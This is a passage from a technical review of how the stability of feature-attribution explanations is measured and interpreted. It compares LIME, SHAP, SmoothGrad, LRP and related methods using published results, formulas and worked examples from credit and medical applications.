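LRP's stability, measured by cosine similarity, was 0.008. A score this close to zero means that nearly identical heartbeats received explanations with almost nothing in common. It did not exceed 0.010 for either network at either visit. Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret LRP's localisation values.

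They blame LRP itself, but the cause could also be a numerical problem in applying it to this kind of network, since Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not find LRP unusually bad on digits. Either way, a hospital would have to reject these maps. Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers, had the opposite problem. It was almost perfectly stable but had almost no faithfulness, so passing a stability test is not enough.

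The study also suggests that developers can use stability scores to decide how to present data to a model, as well as to choose an explanation method. Colouring the heartbeats raised the stability of plain gradients from 0.53 to 0.70. Most methods were still more stable with colour when the comparison covered only the 20 heartbeats that both networks had classified correctly.

### Choosing between methods

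The clearest recent example of a robustness test changing which explanation method people used comes from research on public data. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) wanted to combine explanations from several models into one. To choose a method for the neural network, they compared LIME, SHAP and DeepLIFT on five tabular datasets. They perturbed each record by pulling it slightly towards a typical real one, then scored each method by the average rank correlation between the original explanation and those of the perturbed copies.

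| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Bank | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Adult | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Cancer | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| White wine | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

On the credit data, SHAP's ranking of the features for one applicant was almost no help in predicting its ranking for a very similar applicant. Vascotto and colleagues left LIME and SHAP out of their system, citing these scores and earlier studies with similar findings. They had already noticed in preliminary experiments that DeepLIFT was more consistent.

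It would be a mistake to read the table as a verdict on SHAP in general. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, tested LIME and SHAP on four public healthcare datasets and found SHAP quite stable. They explained a random forest and used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that calculates contributions for tree models exactly. After adding very slight random noise to each patient's record, they summed the changes in all the features' contributions:

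| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 0.048 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| Breast cancer | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| Early signs of diabetes | 0.067 | 0.0002 |

For one patient in the diabetes data, LIME's explanation changed noticeably in content and size, although the predicted class stayed the same. I suspect most developers would see that as a reason to prefer SHAP for this forest.

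A random forest's output changes only when an input crosses one of its cut-offs, and noise this slight will rarely push a value across. Much of the change in LIME's explanations therefore probably came from LIME's own random sampling, or from the way it sorts values into bins, rather than from the forest. Qureshi and colleagues also say that their noise does not represent realistic changes in a patient, and that their advice is for debugging models, not for clinical deployment.

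They also measured fidelity. LIME's simplified model predicted the same class as the forest for 98 percent of the breast cancer records but only 54 percent of the retinopathy records, yet its stability scores on the two datasets were nearly identical. A check of stability alone would have missed this difference in fidelity.

Schäfer, Vanek and Wiese (2024), in *Quantifying Explanation Stability and Robustness*, propose that software could automatically pick the explanation method that scores highest on their tests. They explained a model that predicts whether stroke patients in intensive care will die, using records of 2,655 stays. Their score averages two measures. One compares explanations before and after patients' records are slightly altered, and the other checks whether patients who form natural groups have explanations that fall into the same groups. SHAP scored 0.71, ALE (accumulated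 local effects, which tracks how predictions change along each feature) 0.55, LIME 0.46 and Anchors 0.36.

I would be wary of choosing an explanation method by this score. Anchors explains a prediction with an if–then rule, so Schäfer and colleagues had to use a different distance measure for it than for the other methods, and they attribute its poor result on the grouping part of the score to this measure. They also concede that the combined score is hard to interpret. It would be safer to choose from a ranking of similar methods under one distance measure.

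In 2025 or 2026, no hospital or lender appears to have published an account of replacing the explanation method in a working system because of a robustness test. The evidence that these tests change practice comes from researchers choosing tools for their own experiments.

### Choosing between models

A developer can also compare models using the same explanation method. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) does this for business decisions, using an index that is higher when explanations are more stable. With LIME on the German Credit data, a random forest scored 0.79, while three boosted-tree models scored between 0.64 and 0.71. On data about telephone customers, all four models scored between 0.80 and 0.83, so the choice of model made little difference.

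In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to tell five conditions apart on chest X-rays. They then compared each network's saliency maps, on unchanged X-rays, from before and after the last phase of training. Accuracy would not have been a substitute for this comparison, because all three networks classified the conditions almost perfectly. To keep changed diagnoses from affecting the result, they used only the 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times.

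With a saliency method called LayerCAM, the maps from InceptionV3 overlapped by 0.78 on average, those from DenseNet201 by 0.70 and those from ResNet50V2 by 0.52. With a related method, Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the highest overlap at 0.69, while InceptionV3 dropped to 0.64 and ResNet50V2 to 0.38. A hospital that wanted the network with the steadiest maps would therefore pick a different one depending on the method, and accuracy would not help it decide. Some of the change in the maps may reflect real learning, since the networks improved between the two measurements.

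### Warning the person who reads the explanation

A robustness test can also show which individual explanations are fragile, which is useful even if nobody changes the method or the model. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If slight noise moves the highlighted area to another part of the scan, the doctor should know before relying on the map.

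Some evidence suggests that people want this information. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants said they were told nothing about the quality and reliability of the explanations. They felt they might not be able to trust the explanations and said they would not use them in practice. They also asked for information on how certain the prediction was, so a stability score would meet only part of their request.

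*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) is a framework for medical AI that Elangovan and Ting describe as work from the US Food and Drug Administration. It lists consistency first among its four criteria for explanations. The others are plausibility, fidelity and usefulness.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) argues that the reasons lenders give in refusal notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act must be stable to be legally defensible. Its test trains the same kind of model 100 times from different random seeds and checks whether SHAP ranks the features similarly each time. This shows whether the reasons would stay the same after retraining, but not whether two nearly identical applicants would get the same reasons. A lender could check that with the procedure from the first section and have staff review any refusal whose main reasons change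 among close neighbours.

Vascotto and colleagues tested whether a low stability score for a single case signals a problem. They reasoned that explanations should be most stable where different models agree on the prediction, so they checked whether the score could separate records on which their three models agreed from records on which they did not. On their measure of separation, a perfect stability score would get 1 and a useless one 0.5.

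For DeepLIFT, the value was 0.67 on the home-equity data, which is better than chance but would produce many false alarms. On the bank data it was 0.39, meaning that explanations tended to be more stable where the models disagreed. The combined explanation reached 0.92 on the cancer data, but that test set had only 50 records, and the models disagreed on four. Agreement between models is also only an indirect sign that they are right, since three models can agree and all be wrong. Lenders who want to use such a score as a warning would first have to check it on their own cases.

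In at least one medical system, researchers have measured the stability of explanations, but an unstable explanation triggers no warning. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, built a classifier for skin lesions that can accept its own prediction, ask for a review or defer to a specialist. In a separate audit on other images, they measured how stable two kinds of saliency map were under perturbation. They treated the results as descriptive evidence and deliberately kept them out of the decision about what happens to a case, so an unstable saliency map does not change how the system handles a lesion.

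## Does a poor score mean that the explanation method is at fault?

A poor stability score can come from the explanation method, the model or both. If the model relies on different features for two neighbouring inputs, an accurate explanation has to change between them. The usual test discards perturbed copies whose predicted label has changed, but a model can predict the same label from different features.

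An explanation method can score poorly even when its explanations are correct. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two numbers, its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). Both gradients are correct, but the local Lipschitz ratio for the pair is 100. A method that returned (1, 0) at both points would get a perfect score despite being wrong at the second.

Ghorbani and colleagues concede that, in their own experiments, the saliency map correctly captures the network's sensitivity at the perturbed input, and they attribute the change in the map to the network's fragility. Any pass mark for stability has the same problem. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that limiting the local Lipschitz ratio makes explanations insensitive to all small perturbations, including those that change the prediction.

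### Curvature and the number of features

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the instability of gradients to the model's curvature. Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for the predicted class and $\delta$ a small perturbation. Then

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

Here $\nabla S$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope for feature *i* changes as feature *j* increases. A gradient can change only if the model is curved somewhere. A linear model, $S = w^\top x$ with fixed weights $w$, has a Hessian containing only zeros, so its gradient explanation is perfectly stable.

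The simplest curved model passes the weighted sum through a curve $g$, for example the S-shaped curve that turns a credit score into a probability. For $S = g(w^\top x)$, the relative change in the gradient of feature *i* is

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)} \; w^\top \delta$$

where $g'$ and $g''$ are the curve's first and second derivatives. The number of features enters through $w^\top \delta$. Suppose a tester may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, and raises the features with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. All the changes then push the sum in the same direction, and $w^\top \delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If *d* weights of equal size form a list of length 1, each is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the total is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. That is 4.5$\varepsilon$ for a loan table with 20 columns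 and 388$\varepsilon$ for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect on the sum is about $\varepsilon$ regardless of the number of features. This helps explain why perturbations found by search do much more damage than random noise.

The growth with dimension also depends on how the tester measures the perturbation. A change of $\varepsilon$ to every pixel has a Euclidean length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The local Lipschitz ratio divides by that length, so in this simple model it does not grow with dimension. The ranking of the features cannot change in this model either, because every feature's gradient changes by the same proportion. The ranking can change only if a network has several hidden units with different weights, as real networks do, because a perturbation can then strengthen one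 unit's contribution relative to another's.

Ghorbani and colleagues found explanations more robust on small images (32 by 32 pixels) than on ImageNet photographs, as their analysis predicts. But they used a different network for each dataset, so image size may not be the only cause.

### The same method on a smoother model

If the model causes part of the instability, changing the model while keeping the explanation method should change the score. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) trained three versions of a four-layer network, with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on how fast each layer's output may change. They explained all three with SHAP, RISE and CXPlain (which estimates the effect of removing one feature at a time). Each method was more stable on the smoother versions. Some of the gain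 may come from scale, because a model whose output varies less gets smaller SHAP contributions and their measure doesn't rescale the explanations. But in their two-feature illustration, the explanations of neighbouring points also became more similar in direction.

They also proved that if a model's output never changes by more than *L* times the change in the input, the SHAP explanations of two neighbouring inputs differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ times the distance between the inputs, where *d* is the number of features. This guarantees that SHAP is fairly stable on a smooth model with few features, but it doesn't imply that SHAP is unstable on a rough one.

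For max(*x*₁, *x*₂), *L* is 1 and *d* is 2, so the limit is about 2.8. With a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP gives (0.505, 0.495) at the first point and (0.495, 0.505) at the second, a ratio of 1. The gradient's ratio for the same pair is 100. Neither result is wrong. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas SHAP divides the whole rise from the baseline between the two inputs, either of which could have produced nearly all of it alone. So even when two methods explain the same model, one may score worse only because the quantity it measures changes faster with the input.

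How a saliency map looks also depends partly on the model. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, trained image classifiers to different degrees of robustness and computed plain gradients for all of them. On ImageNet, the more robust the classifier's predictions were, the more closely its gradient maps resembled the input images. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes making explanations more stable during training by adding a penalty on the size of the Hessian.

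Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability is a property of the model and the explanation method together. They want researchers who claim that explanations are stable to report results for at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They also want manufacturers of medical devices to name the explanation method in regulatory submissions and to validate the device again if they change the method. Their evidence comes from changes during training, not from perturbed inputs, but the same reasoning applies to robustness tests.

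### What is the explanation for?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether explanations should be robust when the model is not. They imagined an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, where the noise matters only for some inputs, and asked whether the explanation should include the noisy pixels.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's answer depends on the purpose of the explanation. A developer debugging the classifier needs to trace its output back to everything that influenced it, including noise. Someone who wants to understand both the classifier and the thing it classifies needs to know which features the classifier relies on consistently across the neighbourhood. For that person, they argue, the explanation should be at least as robust as the model, and perhaps more so. A poor score would then be a good reason to reject a method, even if it was accurate at every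 point.

A method can provide such explanations by smoothing. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, keep the network for its predictions but explain a smoother copy of it. In the copy, a rounded curve called softplus replaces each ReLU's sharp corner, and a number $\beta$ sets how sharply the curve bends. The two-number model can be written as *x*₂ + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), which contains one ReLU. With $\beta$ = 100, the gradients at the two points change from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73). With $\beta$ = 1, close to the value Dombrowski and colleagues recommend for image networks, both are about (0.50, 0.50).

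This describes the neighbourhood reasonably well, where either number may be the larger. But it would mislead a developer who wants to know what the model did at (1.00, 0.99), where a slight change to the second number has no effect.

A refused applicant needs an explanation for another purpose, to learn what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that this purpose can conflict with stability. They call an explanation recourse sensitive if it points in a direction that gets the user a better result whenever one is within reach. They showed that, for any reasonable definition of a better result, some continuous models have no feature attribution that is both recourse sensitive and free of sudden jumps.

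One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. The software squares the difference in average brightness between person and background and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the squared difference must be at least 1, and the user can change the difference, before squaring, by at most 1.

If the person is lighter than the background by 0.1, the user has to make the person lighter, because making the person darker instead would require a change of 1.1. If the person is darker by 0.1, the user has to make the person darker. The software rejects these two nearly identical photographs with the same score, but the correct advice for them is opposite. An explanation that changed gradually from one to the other would have to pass through zero, where it would give no advice, even though either direction would work at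 equal brightness.

The theorem doesn't apply to every model. A linear model always has the same best direction, so its explanation can be both stable and useful. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning several explanations when there are several good options. But before a bank rejects an explanation method because its advice changes abruptly between similar applicants, it should check whether the best advice also changes abruptly.

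### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a score that takes the model into account. They objected that the local Lipschitz estimate assumes the model behaves similarly on similar inputs. In a small demonstration, they perturbed inputs to a two-layer network without changing the predicted class, but the network's internal representations of some perturbed inputs were closer to those of the other class than to those of the original inputs.

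Their three scores share a numerator, the relative change in the explanation:

$$N(x, x') = \left\lVert \frac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert_p$$

The division works feature by feature, and the bars with *p* stand for a measure of length, such as Euclidean length. The scores differ in the denominator:

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{N(x, x')}{\max\left(\left\lVert \frac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert_p,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

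$$\text{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{N(x, x')}{\max\left(\left\lVert \frac{\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}(x')}{\mathcal{L}(x)} \right\rVert_p,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{N(x, x')}{\max\left(\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert_p,\; \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Relative input stability (RIS) divides by the relative change in the input. Relative representation stability (RRS) divides by the relative change in $\mathcal{L}$, the values inside one of the network's layers. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the change in $h$, the model's output scores before it converts them to probabilities. Each measure takes the maximum over neighbours with the same predicted label, and a higher score means less stability. The small number $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero.

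Nothing prevents division by zero in the numerator. For the pair from the two-number model, the relative change is (1 − 0)/1 = 1 for the first feature and (0 − 1)/0 for the second, which is undefined. Software has to replace the zero with some small number, and the score then depends on that number. The table shows the scores with 0.01 and with 0.001. The RRS scores are for a hidden layer that computes *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂, and the ROS scores use an $\epsilon_{\min}$ of 0.001.

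| Score for this pair | Denominator | Zero replaced by 0.01 | Zero replaced by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIS | 0.014 | about 7,000 | about 70,000 |
| RRS | 2.0 | 50 | 500 |
| ROS | 0, raised to 0.001 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Nearly all of each score comes from the feature that had no importance at the original input. Dividing by the length of the whole explanation would avoid this and give a numerator of 1.41.

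Zeros in the input cause the opposite problem. If an applicant has no missed payments and a copy has one, the relative change in that column is infinite, and RIS falls to 0 however much the explanation changes.

ROS gives its worst result here to a correct explanation, because the output is 1.00 at both points. RRS comes closer to what Agarwal and colleagues wanted. The value of *x*₁ − *x*₂ goes from 0.01 to −0.01, a relative change of 200 percent, and this large denominator lowers the score. However, a hidden unit with no effect on the output would also lower the score if its value were near zero. RRS can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function and receive the same explanations.

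In the experiment described in the first section, Agarwal and colleagues computed the scores for logistic regressions and networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. Besides the German Credit data, they used court records of 18,876 defendants and census records of 48,842 people. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on average under RRS and ROS, leading the others by 12.7 percent.

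The result doesn't show that SmoothGrad is better once the model's share is taken out. For any pair of inputs, the denominator is the same for every explanation method, so dividing by it can change which pairs count as the worst but not which method is more stable on a given pair. SmoothGrad also had an advantage because it averaged gradients over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the noise the test added to continuous features.

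### Comparing only inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti and colleagues changed the choice of neighbours instead. They argued that the robustness of an explanation method should not depend on how well someone trained the model, and that two inputs count as similar only if the model treats them similarly. Their neighbourhood is

$$\mathcal{S} = \{x' : |F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \tau,\; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \le \rho\}$$

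where $F_y$ is the raw output score for the predicted class, $\tau$ is the largest allowed difference in that score and $\rho$ is the radius. Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average distance between the explanations:

$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \mathcal{S}} \, \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2$$

Kiourti and colleagues produced the neighbours by training a separate image generator for each original image, on about 1,500 copies of that image. A second network learned to tell generated images from the original, which pushed the generator to produce close likenesses. Further training terms also controlled the output.

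They then trained two models on each of three image collections, stopping one of them after only one or two passes through the data. Under an older score, average-sensitivity, the order of the explanation methods differed between the good model and the bad one:

| Images | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained | Example of a change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 69.0% | SmoothGrad from second to first |
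| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 83.9% | 56.9% | Integrated gradients from last to fourth |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% | Guided backpropagation from third to last |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the plain gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network. Under OSR, the order was the same for both models in all three cases. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR exposes weaknesses in the explanation method, not in the network.

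A ranking of methods that stays the same across models is weak evidence that the explanation method is at fault for a poor score. OSR uses plain distances without rescaling the explanations, so a method that produces small numbers will tend to score well on any model. It also isn't clear that the ranking should stay the same. If stability is a property of the model and method together, as Elangovan and Ting argue, the most stable method for one model may not be the most stable for another.

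The outputs were also less similar than the name suggests. Kiourti and colleagues set $\tau$ to 5, and a drop of 5 in the raw score reduces a probability of 99.9 percent to about 87 percent if the other classes' scores stay the same. Their training formula even penalises generated images whose score has fallen by less than 5, which pushes the outputs apart.

A stricter limit would help with some models. In the model $S = g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, two inputs with the same output have the same weighted sum and therefore the same gradient. Matching the outputs exactly would then remove the model's entire contribution to the score. This would not help with the two-number model, because both outputs are already 1.00.

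The two cases differ in the shape of their contours, the lines along which the output is constant. The gradient always points at right angles to the contour. In the first model the contours are straight, so the gradient stays the same along them. In the two-number model, the contour for an output of 1.00 has a sharp corner at (1, 1), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

Dombrowski and colleagues showed that deep networks have sharply bent contours too. They perturbed photographs to make their explanations resemble those of unrelated images, for example giving a dog the saliency map of a cat. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried, on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically changed by only around 0.001, so these pairs would pass almost any test for similar outputs.

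For networks with softplus units, they proved that the gradient's direction changes between two inputs with equal output by at most the contour's maximum curvature times the length of the path along the contour between them. Matching the outputs keeps both inputs on the same contour, but the contour can still curve, so OSR still depends on both the model and the explanation method.

### When the right change is known

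A tester can identify a fault in the method by using perturbations for which the correct change in the explanation is known in advance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, used models whose output stays exactly the same under certain rearrangements of the input. One example is a model that gives the same result when a heart recording shifts in time. If it relies on a particular spike, the highlighted region should move with the spike. Their score is

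$$\text{Equiv}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big(\phi(gx),\; g\phi(x)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the set of rearrangements, $gx$ is the rearranged input, and $s$ is the cosine similarity. The formula compares the explanation of the rearranged input with the original explanation rearranged in the same way. A perfect method scores 1.

The two-number model has this property because swapping the numbers doesn't change the larger one. Swapping turns the input (1.00, 0.99) into (0.99, 1.00) and its gradient (1, 0) into (0, 1), which is the gradient at the new input. The two inputs that gave a Lipschitz ratio of 100 therefore get a perfect score of 1.

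Other methods do fail the test. In an example from Crabbé and van der Schaar, the model gives a picture of a T-shirt the same probability before and after the rearrangement, but Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP based on gradients, produces maps that don't correspond. The model can't be responsible for that mismatch. Crabbé and van der Schaar also offer a partial remedy for explanations that should not change at all, such as a list of the most influential training examples. They average the explanations over many rearrangements, which makes them more consistent.

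Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, had used a simpler transformation, a constant shift of the input that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose one network takes pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Another takes the same values minus 1, and constants in its first layer cancel the shift, so both networks give the same output for every picture. If the gradient for a white pixel is 0.3 in both, gradient times input gives that pixel a score of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 in the first network and 0.3 × 0 = 0 in the second. Plain gradients pass this test, but Kindermans and colleagues found that many methods fail it.

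Rearrangements like these exist for images, recordings and networks of connected items, but Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tables, because an applicant's income can't be swapped with their number of missed payments. Some faults in explanation methods still show up on tables. Khan and colleagues point out that LIME has an option to sort each column's values into bins before explaining a prediction. Two applicants in the same bins then get the same explanation, but two almost identical applicants on either side of a bin border can get completely different ones, however smooth the model is.

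A lender could test whether the explanation method is at fault by running it on a linear model with the same columns as the real one. The linear model's weights are known and are the same for every applicant, so if the explanation jumps between applicants who earn 2,400 and 2,410 euros, the method has caused the jump.

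## Does a good score mean that the explanation is right?

A method can get a perfect stability score without using the model. Suppose a bank's software gives every refused applicant the same attribution, with missed payments ranked first. No perturbation can change this explanation, so its local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and average-sensitivity are all 0, and its rank correlation and top-*k* overlap are both 1. These scores would stay the same if the bank switched to a model that refused applicants based on their postcode.

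An edge detector is a less extreme case and harder to spot. It draws the outlines in a photograph, and the result can look much like a saliency map of the object. Slight noise barely moves the outlines, so the edge detector could do well on a robustness test. Yet it would produce the same drawing for every classifier, trained or untrained. A robustness test can't detect this because it keeps the model fixed.

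### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a complementary test that keeps the input fixed and changes the model. In one version, the tester replaces the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers and explains the same image again, then repeats this for each earlier layer in turn until nothing the network learned remains. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal, so a constant explanation and an edge detector, which don't change, both fail.

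*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats this check and finds that some methods' maps keep part of their structure even when every layer is random. It also tests stability on ViT-B/16, an image classifier that processes a photograph in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A form of layer-wise relevance propagation was the most stable method, with a max-sensitivity of 0.166, compared with 1.290 for plain gradients. The same method kept the most structure after randomisation, with a rank correlation of 0.454 between its maps for the trained and the random network.

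Some of its stability may therefore come from the image or the network's architecture rather than from anything the network learned. This result covers only one method on one network, so it doesn't show how common this is. The method was still more faithful than plain gradients.

The paper also compares the calculations behind the maps. These methods trace the output back to the pixels along many paths through the network, then sum the paths into one number per pixel. After randomisation, the weight on the individual paths had changed almost completely, even where the maps still looked alike. A method can therefore use the trained weights but lose that information when it sums the paths. A doctor who sees only the map can't recover the lost information, and the paper acknowledges that such maps still fail the check.

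Passing the check doesn't prove that an explanation is right either. A program that reports every gradient with the wrong sign would pass, because its maps change completely when the weights do.

### SmoothGrad and integrated gradients

A more direct test removes features and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Kiourti and colleagues did this alongside their robustness tests, using a score from Bhatt and colleagues:

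$$\mu_F(x) = \underset{S}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x),\; F(x) - F(x_{S \to b})\right)$$

$S$ is a random set of features, such as 392 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit. The sum is the total importance the explanation gives to those features. $F(x) - F(x_{S \to b})$ is the drop in the model's output when the tester replaces them with neutral values $b$, which were black for the digits and the average image for the other datasets. The score is the correlation between the two quantities over many choices of $S$, so 1 is best.

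SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had low stability but were more faithful. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a general trade-off between stability and faithfulness, but they don't claim to have found one.

The faithfulness score favours some methods for a reason unrelated to smoothing. Suppose a model adds up the pixels of a black-and-white picture, where white is 1 and black is 0. The gradient is correctly 1 for every pixel, so every set of 392 pixels has the same total importance. But the effect of blacking out a set depends on how many of its pixels are white, and totals that never vary can't correlate with that effect. Integrated gradients, with a black baseline, gives 1 to white pixels and 0 to black ones and scores a perfect 1. Both explanations are correct, but only integrated gradients measures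 the effect of blacking out pixels, which is what the score tests.

SmoothGrad averages gradients, so it shares this disadvantage with plain gradients. It scored below them as well, so the smoothing itself probably lowered its score further.

### What smoothing gains and loses

SmoothGrad's explanation is the average gradient around the input:

$$\phi_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\nabla F(x + z)\right]$$

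Here $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. SmoothGrad averages over almost the same region for two neighbouring inputs, so their explanations are similar. More noise makes the regions overlap more. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves an upper limit on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change. The limit is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so doubling $\sigma$ cuts it to a quarter.

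The drawback is that the average includes gradients from other inputs, where the model may behave differently. The model from earlier sections that outputs the larger of two numbers shows both effects:

| Noise ($\sigma$) | Explanation at (1.00, 0.99) | Explanation at (0.99, 1.00) | Distance between the two | Distance from the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
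| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.76) | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.08 | 0.67 |

As the noise increases, the two explanations become more alike and each moves away from its plain gradient. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, describe this as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. They define fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map, and prove an upper bound proportional to $\sigma$ on the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. Their definition makes a trade-off almost inevitable, since any smoothing that changes the map counts as a loss of fidelity. They also study a different kind of stability, namely whether the maps stay similar when the training data change.

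It's less clear that the smoothed explanation is worse if we judge it by how well it predicts the model's behaviour. Yeh and colleagues measure this with infidelity, for which lower is better:

$$\text{INFD}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \phi(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

The tester subtracts a change $I$ from the input $x$. According to the explanation, the output should then fall by $I^\top \phi(x)$. It actually falls by $F(x) - F(x - I)$.

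One test starts from (1.00, 0.99) and raises or lowers one number at a time by 0.1. The plain gradient predicts two of the four results exactly but is off by 0.09 on the other two. For example, it predicts that raising the second number has no effect, but the output rises to 1.09. Its infidelity is about 0.0041. The explanation smoothed with $\sigma$ = 0.1 is off by less than 0.05 every time, and its infidelity is about 0.0020. If the changes are only 0.001, the plain gradient predicts all four results exactly, but the smoothed explanation does not.

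Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction. They argue that stability and fidelity are "not strictly opposed" and that the real conflict is between fidelity at one point and average fidelity across the neighbourhood. They also cite a proof by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen infidelity.

An early version of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (Yeh et al., 2019) gives an example in which smoothing helps with both. At the input (20, 11.9), the model's gradient is (1, 0), which makes the second number seem irrelevant, but raising that number by 4 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2. The average also stays nearly the same for all inputs, while the plain gradient flips to (0, 1) at (20, 12.1).

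### Does the trade-off appear on real networks?

The recent evidence is mixed. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that methods such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by explaining a substitute for the network, which makes the maps less faithful to the network itself. They define this distortion as an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods.

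On ViT-B/16, however, SmoothGrad scored better than plain gradients on both robustness and faithfulness. *Playing the Network Backward* reports a max-sensitivity of 0.597 for SmoothGrad and 1.290 for plain gradients. Its faithfulness test removes the pixels ranked most important first and tracks the model's score, so a lower average is better. Over the first 20 percent of removals, SmoothGrad averaged 7.02 and plain gradients 8.08.

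Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, contradict the ranking that Kiourti and colleagues found. They tested 500 ImageNet photographs on several networks. On ResNet18, SmoothGrad was slightly more stable than integrated gradients (max-sensitivity 0.898 against 0.991) and was also more faithful (correlation 0.444 against 0.312).

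The difference may come from how the testers removed pixels, since Decker and colleagues replaced them with a blurred version of the image. Another table gives their results for replacing pixels with zeros or the image's mean, and there integrated gradients did better, 0.43 to about 0.33. But that table also lists integrated gradients as more stable, which contradicts the main results, so the labels of the two rows may be swapped.

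Decker and colleagues also tried to improve stability and faithfulness together by taking a weighted average of seven methods' maps. They chose the weights for each image using a small sample of test perturbations, then scored the averaged map on new perturbations. The table compares three ways of choosing the weights with the best single-method result on each measure. Lower is better in both columns.

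| ResNet18 | Relative input stability | Infidelity (pixels set to zero) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method on each measure | 3.61 | 3.14 |
| Weights chosen for stability | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Weights chosen for both | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 5.73 | 2.82 |

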